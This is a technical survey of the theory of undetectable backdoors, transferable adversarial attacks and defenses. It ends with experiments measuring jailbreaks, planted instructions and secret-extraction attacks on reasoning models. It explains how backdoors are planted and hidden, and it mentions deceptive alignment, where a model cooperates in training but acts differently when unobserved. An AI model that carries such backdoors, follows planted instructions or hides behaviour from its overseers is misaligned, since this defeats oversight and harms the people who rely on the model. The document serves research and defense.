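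The attacker takes a natural input and replaces the encrypted 0 with an encryption of a random bit. Even a defender that diagnoses every scan perfectly can't tell whether to reverse the answer, so it is again wrong half the time. To prove this, Gluch and colleagues pick the scan on which a supposedly successful defender does best and build that scan and its diagnosis into the codebreaker, so any remaining success must come from reading the encrypted bit.

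The result shows that a simple or well-understood task is not automatically safe from transferable attacks. But the attack depends entirely on the part the designer added. The scan itself is unchanged, and no radiologist would accept that an attached code reverses a diagnosis. Defenders can't learn this rule from the examples, which never contain an encrypted 1. They know it only because, by assumption, all parties in the model know the task.

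### Points near a hidden boundary

An earlier construction by Głuch and colleagues, in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, uses encryption only to hide the attack. The errors come from having too few examples. Inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the center divides them into two classes. Half the examples show a point and its label unencrypted, and the other half show both encrypted, along with the public key.

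The encryption is fully homomorphic because otherwise nobody could answer the encrypted half of the inputs. Encryption is randomized, so each label has a vast number of valid encryptions, all of which count as correct answers. The task is therefore not strictly a classification task.

The attacker estimates the line from the open examples and picks random points close to it. It encrypts these points and mixes them with ordinary open points in equal proportions. The defender sees the usual mixture of open and encrypted inputs and cannot tell that the encrypted points lie close to the line.

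The task needs both encrypted and unencrypted examples. The attacker could learn a classifier only in encrypted form if all examples were encrypted, and so would not know where the boundary is. If none were encrypted, the defender would notice the crowding.

A party with K examples can locate the boundary only to within about 1/K of the circle. The attacker needs to locate it only to within about ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε examples. The defender must then classify points the attacker draws from within about ε of the boundary. To get all but a fraction ε of them right, it must locate the boundary to within about ε², which takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. An attacker can therefore defeat a defender that has many more examples.

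This text's own calculation uses ε = 0.01 and counts only examples. An attacker with 200 examples can read about 100 of them. It then draws half of its inputs from a zone within 1% of the circumference from either end of its estimated line. The zone covers 4% of the circle and contains the true boundary about 98% of the time. A defender with 300 examples can use all of them, including the encrypted ones, and misclassifies about 0.17% of the circle on average. Nearly all of these errors lie inside the zone, where the defender misclassifies about 4% of the points. Its error on the whole batch is therefore about 2%, or 2ε, the level at which the attack counts as successful.

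The attacker's advantage is therefore small at ε = 0.01, where an attacker with 200 examples can defeat defenders with up to 300. At ε = 0.0001, an attacker with 20,000 examples can defeat defenders with up to about 3 million.

The published theorem is stated in terms of gates and has much worse constants. The attacker has size 1,000/ε^1.3, where the exponent exceeds 1 because encryption adds computation, and the defender has size 1/(100ε²). At ε = 0.01, the attacker has about 400,000 gates and the defender has 100. The attacker is smaller than the defender only when ε is below about 0.00000007.

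The defender's constant also needs a correction. The proof uses the lemma that K examples give an error of at most 1/(2K) with probability at most 3%. This is false for K = 1, because a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of exactly 1/2. A smaller constant fixes the proof without changing the growth with 1/ε².

The attack on the circle task is weaker than the one on the public-key task. It raises the error to just over 2ε instead of one half, and a defender can overcome it by drawing more examples, without breaking the encryption. It also relies on homomorphic encryption, which is a stronger assumption than public-key encryption because it implies a kind of hash function that, as Gluch and colleagues note, cannot be built from public-key encryption used as a black box.

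### Flagging every input the data leave open

For other tasks, we can write down a defense that withstands attackers of any size. Gluch and colleagues give one for threshold functions, which label a number 1 if it is at least some unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. The defender draws labeled examples, publishes a threshold that fits them, and keeps the examples private. It flags a new input if the examples are consistent with both label 0 and label 1 for that input.

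Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 999,999 and the true threshold is 400,000. Among 1,000 examples, the largest one labeled 0 is 399,300 and the smallest one labeled 1 is 400,900. The defender publishes 399,301 as its threshold, so it mislabels the 699 numbers from 399,301 to 399,999. It flags all 1,599 numbers strictly between the two examples, which make up about 0.16% of natural inputs.

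This defense resists every attacker because the defender flags all of its own errors. If the model is wrong on some input, the model and the correct rule both fit the data but disagree on that input, so both labels are possible and the defender flags it. This holds however much computation the attacker used to find the error, and it would hold even if the attacker had seen the private examples.

In the general bound, the defender flags at most a fraction 2ε + δ of natural inputs on average, where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of an unlucky sample. If both are 1%, that is at most 3%. If an attacker causes errors on 20% of its inputs, the defender flags at least 20% of the attacker's inputs, noticeably more than the rate for natural ones. The number of examples the defender needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so it needs only slightly more examples than ordinary learning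 does.

The rule works for any class of classifiers if the defender can efficiently find a classifier that fits given data, and if classifiers that fit the same data rarely disagree on natural inputs. The second condition fails even for some simple classes. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Kivinen's 1990 result that a learner who may never make an error, and may reject only a few inputs, needs exponentially many examples to learn rectangles.

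### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this obstacle by allowing a few errors and looking at all test inputs together. Their algorithm, called Rejectron, applies to every class of bounded VC dimension and works in rounds:

1. Find a classifier h in the class that fits the training examples.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
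3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining inputs with h.

The correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the search would find the correct rule, or one that disagrees with h even more, and the algorithm would continue. So when the algorithm stops, the error is at most ε. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training example, and it rarely rejects natural test inputs because they come from the same distribution as the training examples.

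For threshold functions, the theorem limits both the error and the rejection of natural inputs to about 3.9% with 20,000 training examples, 20,000 test inputs and 99% confidence. The special defense for thresholds, which flags the gap between two neighboring examples, would flag only about 0.01% of natural inputs on average. Rejectron's bound is weaker because it applies to every class with the same VC dimension.

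The two models also make different promises:

| | Fixed defense of Gluch and colleagues | Abstention in the model of Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the defender commits to its rule | Before the attack | After seeing all the test inputs, without labels |
| Wrong answer on a suspicious input | Counts as an error even with a flag | Does not count if the defender rejects the input |
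| Promise | Against each attacker, either few errors or a noticeably different flag rate | Few errors and few rejected natural inputs |
| Limits | Every party has a limited size | The class has bounded VC dimension, and the attacker has no limits |

Under the definition of a fixed defense, the defender may flag any number of natural inputs, though the threshold defense flags few. Rejectron needs a large batch of test inputs, so its guarantee doesn't help a defender who has to judge each input as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, the number of training examples and the number of test inputs must each be at least on the order of d/ε², where d is the VC dimension.

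Building on this guarantee, Głuch and colleagues state that tasks of bounded VC dimension have defenses of polynomial size against all attackers, which rules out transferable attacks. This can't be true of every such task, because the public-key task also has a bounded VC dimension, but fitting a rule there means finding the secret key. If its keys have b bits in total, there are at most 2^b possible rules, so its VC dimension is at most b.

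Rejectron is efficient only if the defender can fit classifiers efficiently, as Goldwasser and colleagues say. With unlimited computation, Rejectron would defeat the attack on the public-key task. The tasks that have a defense therefore differ from the one that has an attack in how much computation fitting requires, even when the number of examples is modest.

### Why a transferable attack implies hidden differences

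A result by Głuch and colleagues helps explain why these attacks use encryption. They prove that in any transferable attack, natural batches of inputs and the attacker's batches have distributions that are far apart but computationally indistinguishable, provided that the attacker's size is at most the defender's and is enough to learn the task.

By the definition of the attack, defenders can't distinguish the attacker's batches from natural ones. But the two distributions are far apart, and someone who knows all the correct answers can separate them by training an accurate model, running it on a batch and counting the errors. A natural batch almost always has an error rate of at most 2ε. The attacker's batch usually has a higher one, because the attack fools every model within the budget, including this one. A defender can't run this test without the correct answers.

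In the public-key task, the displayed and encrypted bits always match in natural inputs but match only half the time in the attacker's inputs. The total variation distance between the two input distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is therefore one half. For the circle task, the general formula gives a distance of at least 0.40.

Such a pair yields standard cryptographic tools only if both distributions are easy to sample from scratch, as in the win-win theorem of Degwekar and colleagues. Here, sampling requires examples of the task, which may be data such as photographs that no known algorithm generates. Głuch and colleagues therefore leave open whether every transferable attack yields a pseudorandom generator. Their theorem still shows that transferable attacks of this kind exist only for computationally complex tasks.

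### If a lattice assumption weakens

Both attacks depend on their encryption being secure. Gluch and colleagues suggest Regev's public-key scheme as an example, and Głuch and colleagues use a homomorphic scheme by Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan. Both schemes rely on the difficulty of solving noisy linear equations, a problem called learning with errors (LWE). The security theorem for the homomorphic scheme in turn assumes that it is hard to estimate the length of the shortest vector in a lattice.

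On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by its AI model Claude. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, these problems include variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which are related to the US encryption and signature standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

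In plain LWE, the coefficients of the equations are independent random numbers. In Ring-LWE, the coefficients of one equation determine those of many others, roughly by shifting them, which makes keys shorter and computation faster. Module-LWE combines several such blocks. The new algorithm uses this extra structure.

Both schemes can use plain LWE, so neither depends on the structured problems. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, while the main result lowered its long-term confidence in structured ones. But practical homomorphic encryption systems tend to use ring structure for speed, so an efficient implementation of the circle task might be affected. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin called for other foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

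At the key sizes now in use, the algorithm is far slower than known attacks. A review group of 21 researchers estimated that it would need at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The result matters mainly because, if designers scaled up the standards' key sizes in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explained. The group expects the attack to be improved, but NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that a relatively simple change to closely related methods could protect against it.

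Even with a structured scheme, this algorithm would not refute the theorems about polynomial-size defenders. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like n raised to a power of log n. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ, but it still eventually exceeds every polynomial. The theorems also model defenders as ordinary circuits, which can't run a quantum algorithm efficiently as far as anyone knows, so a defender with a quantum computer would be outside the model.

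A partial break of the encryption would weaken the public-key attack gradually. Suppose the best test within the defender's budget returns "yes" 10 percentage points more often for encryptions of 1 than for encryptions of 0. The defender could then answer at most 55% of the attacker's inputs correctly, and its flag rates for natural and adversarial inputs would differ by at most 5 points.

If someone found a fast algorithm for plain LWE, defenders in the circle task could decrypt the attacker's points and see that they cluster near the boundary. The public-key task could use another encryption scheme, because its proof works with any secure one. The threshold defense and the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues would remain valid because they use no encryption.

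## When the trainer plants a backdoor and someone else must repair the model

A bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside supplier can't rule out a backdoor. For example, the supplier could build it so that changing the last digits of the requested amount always gets the loan approved, and sell this trick to applicants. The bank usually has less data and computing power than the supplier, or it would have trained the classifier itself. It can try to detect a backdoor, or it can try to make the classifier safe without knowing whether there is one.

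### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The bank example comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, in which Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that detection can be impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their backdoors work on any input, but using one requires a secret key. A backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell the sabotaged classifier from one that an honest trainer would have produced. The guarantee depends on what the tester sees:

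- **Black-box undetectability.** The tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. If one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, no efficient algorithm finds even one input on which the sabotaged classifier differs from the original, and seeing some backdoored inputs does not help anyone make new ones. But a tester who reads the code may recognize the mechanism.
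- **White-box undetectability.** The tester sees all the weights and the training data. The 2022 proof covers only networks with one hidden layer that has fixed random weights. In these networks, the same change works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change learns the key.

Several precautions fail against such backdoors. Accuracy tests miss them because backdoored inputs almost never occur naturally. A proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data is not enough, since the white-box attack tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Further training may not help either, because any network can be converted into one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

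A backdoor is valuable only if it gives its owner a power that others lack. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one of the white-box constructions from 2022 does not, because people without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples. Their own backdoor works in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input coordinates to m, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by much. The key is a vector that the trainer can add to any input to get a very different input with almost the same output, the reverse of the usual adversarial example.

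The total variation distance between the sabotaged and honest networks is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, so even a tester with unlimited computation can hardly tell them apart if the compression is strong. Honest networks also contain such vectors, but under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can find one. The malicious trainer already knows one, and could also use this knowledge to prove who made the model.

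*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. It assumes that a faint pattern in a few coordinates of otherwise random data is hard to detect. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of inputs, depending on the network. Across all datasets, three standard detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack's success only in some cases.

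Their proof compares the sabotaged model with a copy of the original whose weights contain added random noise, rather than with the original itself. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that such noisy weights do not occur naturally. The proof relies on the noise leaving every answer unchanged, yet in the measurements the sabotaged classifiers were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. A client who knew the original accuracy could notice a drop of 8.5 points with a few hundred test images. Eggen and colleagues built a different attack, which amplifies directions that the network has already learned, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

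### A game with a random trigger

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still recognize an input that sets it off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game over a known class of classifiers:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f from the class.
2. Chance draws an input x* from this distribution as the trigger.
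3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the classifier and can draw more inputs, but only the classifier itself can label them.

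The order of moves is crucial. Suppose the class consists of all classifiers that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, it could make f output 1 only at x* and f* output 1 only at some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a random classifier from the class and an unrelated random input, so it could only guess. Głuch and colleagues note that defense is easier here than against a transferable attack because the trigger is random rather than selected by the attacker, although the attacker in this game has more control over the model.

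With unlimited computation, the defender's chance of winning depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d of the class. The best guaranteed chance is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, so the defender almost always wins if ε is far below 1/d.

At around 1/d, the attacker can hide the backdoor. It takes d points that the class can label in every possible way, makes them the only inputs, labels them at random and then flips the label of x*. The labels are just as random after the flip as before it.

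For smaller ε, the defender can learn a substitute for the classifier and compare answers. Suppose d is 10 and the backdoor affects at most one input in 100,000:

1. The defender draws about 20,000 inputs, labels them with the suspect classifier and uses them to predict the label of the input in question.
2. It repeats this 2,000 times with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote.
3. If the vote contradicts the suspect classifier's own answer, the defender reports a backdoor.

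In each round, the chance that at least one of the 20,000 inputs has a changed label is at most 20%. Rounds with no changed labels use only the original classifier's labels, so they usually predict its answer and outvote the corrupted rounds. The proof bounds the overall chance of failure at about 0.15%.

### What changes in polynomial time

The general prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead, which makes the whole defense run in polynomial time for small enough ε.

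Defense can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random bits, one input in 2^k reaches a given leaf at depth k. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in 1,000 reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

Suppose a backdoor changes a decision tree's output on at most one input in a trillion, or a fraction of about 2⁻⁴⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. If a is below 20, as it almost always is for a random trigger, b must be above 20. The defender therefore only has to run the backdoored tree once and reject the input if it reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

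No such shortcut exists for circuits of polynomial size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it computes, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it started from. The attacker's original classifier f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key. Once the attacker knows x*, it creates a punctured key, which computes the function everywhere except at x* and gives no usable information about the value there. Two changes then lead from f to f*, and no efficient defender can notice either:

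1. The attacker replaces the key with the punctured key and writes the correct value at x* into the program. The program still computes the same function, so the obfuscator hides the change.
2. The attacker flips the written value. To anyone who has only the punctured key, the correct value looks like a coin toss, so the flipped value does too.

A polynomial-time defender therefore wins barely more than half the time. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win, because the VC dimension of these circuits is polynomial in n while the backdoor affects only one input in 2^n.

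Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates during training but behaves differently when it sees no sign of training. The analogy is imperfect because the trigger for deceptive behavior need not be random. They find learning-based defenses unsatisfying against deceptive alignment because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for defenses that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the depth check does for decision trees.

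### Attackers who control only the labels

The obfuscation attack works only if the attacker writes the program directly. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who can act only through the labels of training examples has no comparable advantage. Such an attacker marks each training input according to a secret trigger rule and trains a model that misbehaves on the marked ones. If the model then misbehaves on the new inputs that fit the rule, it has learned the rule. A defender with as many examples, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, can recover the rule by running the same training. An attacker cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

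Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the trigger rule depended on a secret weighted sum of them. When the secret weights picked out a single position, the attackers' models identified new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When all the weights were random, both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, even though the attackers' models had memorized most of their training examples.

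The proof assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, but finding them is the hardest part of a real defender's job. In another experiment, an existing search tool helped to find such examples. They were good enough when the trigger combined up to eight text strings, though the defender needed more examples when it combined more than two. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

### Repair by random shifts

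Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without looking for it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The repaired answers must be essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered, so the supplier gains nothing by choosing a malicious one.

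The method requires a correct rule with a known kind of structure. Suppose inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the correct answer is the last three digits of 7x. The client knows that the rule multiplies x by some fixed number, but not by which. The supplier's model is almost always right, but for x = 123 it outputs 0 instead of 861. To get a safe answer for 123, the client takes these steps:

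1. Draw a random shift, such as 400.
2. Ask the model about the shifted input, 523, and about the shift itself. The answers are 661 and 800.
3. Subtract the second answer from the first. The result is −139, which is 861 modulo 1,000.
4. Repeat with new shifts and output the most common result.

The subtraction works because 7 × 523 − 7 × 400 = 7 × 123, so the client never has to rely on the model's answer for 123. Each of the two queries, on its own, is uniformly random whichever input the attacker targets. If the model errs on 1% of inputs, a round gives a wrong answer with probability at most 2%, and the majority of 15 rounds is wrong less than once in a billion times. The attacker may know the method, but it has to choose which inputs the model gets wrong before the client draws the shifts.

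Randomized smoothing, a common defense against small perturbations, also combines several of the model's answers, but it queries only points near the input. A malicious supplier can corrupt the answers everywhere around that input while barely changing the model's overall accuracy.

### From whole numbers to linear regression

In linear regression, inputs are usually points in a bounded region of n-dimensional space, and values do not wrap around as they do modulo 1,000. A shifted point can land outside the region or in a part that the attacker has corrupted. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use two random points on a line through the input x*:

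1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region.
2. Draw a second point x′ on the line from x* through x to the region's boundary. Favor distant points, so that x′ is also uniformly distributed over the region.
3. Ask the model about both points and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
4. Repeat many times, drop pairs whose distances from x* are too similar, and take the median.

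For example, if the answers are 14 at distance 0.9 and 11 at distance 0.6, the answer falls by 1 for every 0.1 decrease in distance, so the estimate at x*, where the distance is 0, is 5.

This method magnifies small errors. In 100 dimensions, half of the points drawn this way lie in the outermost 0.7% of the line. The two points are therefore usually close together compared with their distance from x*, and extending the line multiplies their errors by roughly n, the number of dimensions. The theorem guarantees repaired answers within δ of the correct linear rule if the model is within δ/(20n) of the true labels on 99% of inputs. With 1,000 dimensions, guaranteeing a repaired error of at most 1 requires an original error of at most 1/20,000 on those inputs.

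Within this margin of error, the attacker can still push answers in a direction of its choice. A second method prevents this systematic bias. It also reduces the magnification from about n to about n^0.9, or from 1,000 to about 500 in this example, ignoring constants. The method needs some labeled examples and assumes that any noise in the true labels is harmless.

### The cost of repair compared with retraining

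A client could always ignore the supplied model and train a new one, so repair is useful only if it takes less computation or data. The table compares the two for the rules that Goldwasser and colleagues study, where s is the security parameter.

| Correct rule | Training from scratch | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Close to linear, n coordinates | At least on the order of n labeled examples | No labeled examples, on the order of s queries per answer |
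| Close to a polynomial of degree d | Labeled examples on the order of n to a power proportional to d | No labeled examples, on the order of ds queries per answer |
| Depends on only log n of n bits | No known polynomial-time method | Polynomial time, with both queries and labeled examples |
| Random label for every input | Labels for most inputs | No real saving |

For linear rules, the number of queries does not depend on n. With s = 40, the algorithm makes at most 25,600 queries per answer, whether inputs have a hundred coordinates or a million. With a million coordinates, those queries contain about 26 billion numbers. A training set of a million examples contains a trillion, so the client handles as many numbers after about 40 repaired answers. How much computation the client saves therefore depends on how many answers it needs, but it saves labeled data regardless.

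The client also has to check that the supplied model is accurate enough, which does require labeled examples. If the model makes no errors on 300 random examples, the client can be about 95% confident that it errs on at most 1% of inputs. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on n either.

For polynomials of degree d in n coordinates, errors are magnified by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d. With n = 100 and d = 3, that factor is about 700 million, ignoring constants, so the supplied model would have to be almost perfectly precise.

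For rules that depend on few bits, the client can produce an entire clean model at once. Such a rule is a weighted sum of parities, each of which indicates whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. The client queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights, then estimates those weights from its own labeled examples. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the attacker can't hide an important parity or add a false one, and so has almost no influence on the result.

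The accuracy requirement is again strict. For rules that depend on log n bits, the model may err on at most one input in 36n². With n = 100, the limit is one error in 360,000 inputs, and confirming that a model meets it takes about a million labeled examples.

If the rule has no structure, repair takes about as much data as learning again. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for rules that give each of the 2^n possible inputs a random label. Knowing one label then reveals nothing about the others, so a defender can only store the labels it has seen and guess the rest. A trainer without the supplied model can do the same with random examples. If the defender uses k examples and q queries, where k and q are each at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs, about 2(k + q) examples are enough on average for the trainer to match it. With 20-bit inputs, a trainer with 400,000 examples can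 match a defender with 100,000 examples and 100,000 queries.

This bound holds even if the supplied model is perfect, but it covers only defenders who can't look inside it. It also counts queries and labeled examples equally. In practice, a query may take a moment of computation while a label takes an expert's time, so repair could still cost less money.

Structure in the rule is not enough if the repair method must work for every distribution of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a result from Feldman (2009) that a trainer could then draw a sample, treat it as the whole distribution and answer the method's queries from it, so queries to a model would save at most a modest factor. The repair theorems therefore assume a particular distribution, such as uniformly random inputs.

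### Why repair can succeed where detection fails

To detect a backdoor, a tester has to decide whether an honest or a malicious trainer produced the model, and cryptography can hide the difference. To repair the model, the client needs only to know that it is accurate on average, which the client can test, and that the correct rule has a certain structure, which is a fact about the world that the supplier cannot control.

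Repair can still expose a backdoor when someone submits a backdoored input, because the repaired answer will differ from the model's own. This is consistent with the backdoor being undetectable, because a tester without the key can't efficiently find such an input. A disagreement between the two answers doesn't prove sabotage, since honestly trained models also make mistakes.

The repair theorems also protect inputs that the attacker chooses, whereas the defendability game requires a random trigger. However, the theorems assume that nature determines the distribution and the correct rule, while in the game the attacker chooses both.

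The main open problem is whether tasks such as image recognition have enough structure for this kind of repair. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the repair could work in practice. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) presents a system that automatically discovers relations like the one between 123, 400 and 523, including some for the sigmoid, a component of many neural networks. However, a relation for one component falls far short of a relation for the whole task.

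Practical removal methods have no comparable guarantee. Eggen and colleagues tried five existing defenses against their backdoor, including pruning, added noise and limits on the size of the weights, and none of them neutralized it without making the model unusable. Published evaluations give clients little help in choosing a defense. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, found that researchers almost never test a defense against attackers who know it, and almost never report how much time, memory or computation it needs.

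## Measured costs of attacking and defending language models

Researchers have measured how much computation attacks and defenses use for language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They have also measured how many training documents an attacker needs to control. Theorems about budgets cover every attacker within a limit, but in these experiments researchers tested only particular attacks, so the results show what is enough to defeat a model but not what is necessary.

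### Computation spent while answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can adjust how many. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack, without training the models against the attacks.

In one group of tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage next to it. The attacker wrote the passage to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as the right answer plus one. Longer passages helped the attacker, but at any fixed length, the attack's success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some tests the rate rose at first, probably because a model that barely reasoned could not work out the attacker's answer either. With enough reasoning,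 instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. At each level, they searched until they had found 20 prompts that made the model break its content rules. They then tested each level with the 80 prompts found at the other four.

| Requested level of reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful prompt | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
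| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Finding a successful prompt took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the number of attempts showed no clear trend across levels 2 to 4. With only 80 prompts, the success rates have a standard error of four to five percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the top three levels on reused prompts.

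More reasoning did not help when attackers rephrased harmful requests as questions with legitimate uses, because the rules did not clearly forbid answering them. It also helped little against images altered to cause errors, where the attack success rate fell from 46% to 39%. Another attack, which made the model reason less, worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor could detect this attack by looking for unusually short reasoning.

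The model's reasoning corresponds to S_answer, the computation that an active defense may carry out after it sees the input. The defender controls this budget in the theory, but in these experiments the attacker's prompt can change how much the model reasons. The experiments also measure the attacker's resources in tokens, attempts or optimization steps instead of gates, so they do not show how many times more computation a defender needs than an attacker.

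### Whether the attacker can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the reasoning off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early.

Longer reasoning helped or did no harm when only the final answers were judged. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions after 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% after 16,000. The share of attacks that failed to extract a secret phrase from it rose from about 60% to 80%. Reasoning length made little difference for openly harmful requests.

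The results reversed when Wu and colleagues also counted forbidden content in the reasoning itself. As the limit on reasoning tokens rose, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% against planted instructions, and by roughly 60 percentage points against attempts to extract secrets. If each token reveals something forbidden with probability at least p, whatever came before it, then the probability that at least one of L tokens does so is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. For p = 1/10,000, this lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

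How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret leaks as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but a planted instruction usually does no harm there if the final answer ignores it. The fall from 90% to below 20% is therefore less alarming than it looks.

A model that can act while it reasons can do harm even if its reasoning is hidden. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call outside software during their reasoning. One model avoided all unsafe calls with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% with 8,000. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. In a public contest, participants did so at least ten times each for o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

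Like the private string in the scheme of Gluch and colleagues, hidden reasoning is not visible to the attacker. But the defender draws the string before the attack, while the model produces its reasoning in response to the attacker's input and may repeat parts of that input.

### What training has to cover first

To explain the weak results on images, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation helps more when the training data resemble the attacked inputs. They tested this by comparing three related models that answer questions about images and had received different amounts of training on attacked images.

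The attack used the model's gradients to alter an image step by step until the model gave a wrong answer chosen in advance. McDonald and colleagues added computation by repeating a defensive instruction up to five times in the prompt. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed without the instruction and with five repetitions. Each limit is the most the attack could change any pixel value, on a scale of 255.

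| Model | Training on attacked images | Limit of 16 | Limit of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 5.7 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 18.8 → 27.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The third model's large gain is clear, but the second model's gain of about 8 steps is not much larger than the standard error of each average, which is about 7 steps.

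In another test, the models classified 200 images that had been altered in advance. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% for the first model, from 56% to 65.5% for the second and from 62% to 73% for the third. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant. The gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 images, so this test is weak evidence that the trained models benefit more. There is stronger evidence from a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, for which thousands of tokens of reasoning substantially improved robustness only after its image-processing part was trained further on attacked images.

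In the theory's terms, S_answer seems to help little here until S_train is large enough. Trainers compute attacked images from ordinary ones, so they mostly need extra computation rather than extra labeled data. The comparison fails in one respect. The theory's defender must withstand every attacker within the budget, so the theory has no measure of how closely the attacks used in training resemble later ones.

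A defender could instead put a separate filter in front of the model. However, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter much weaker than the model can reliably recognize harmful prompts.

### Counting the operations in an attack

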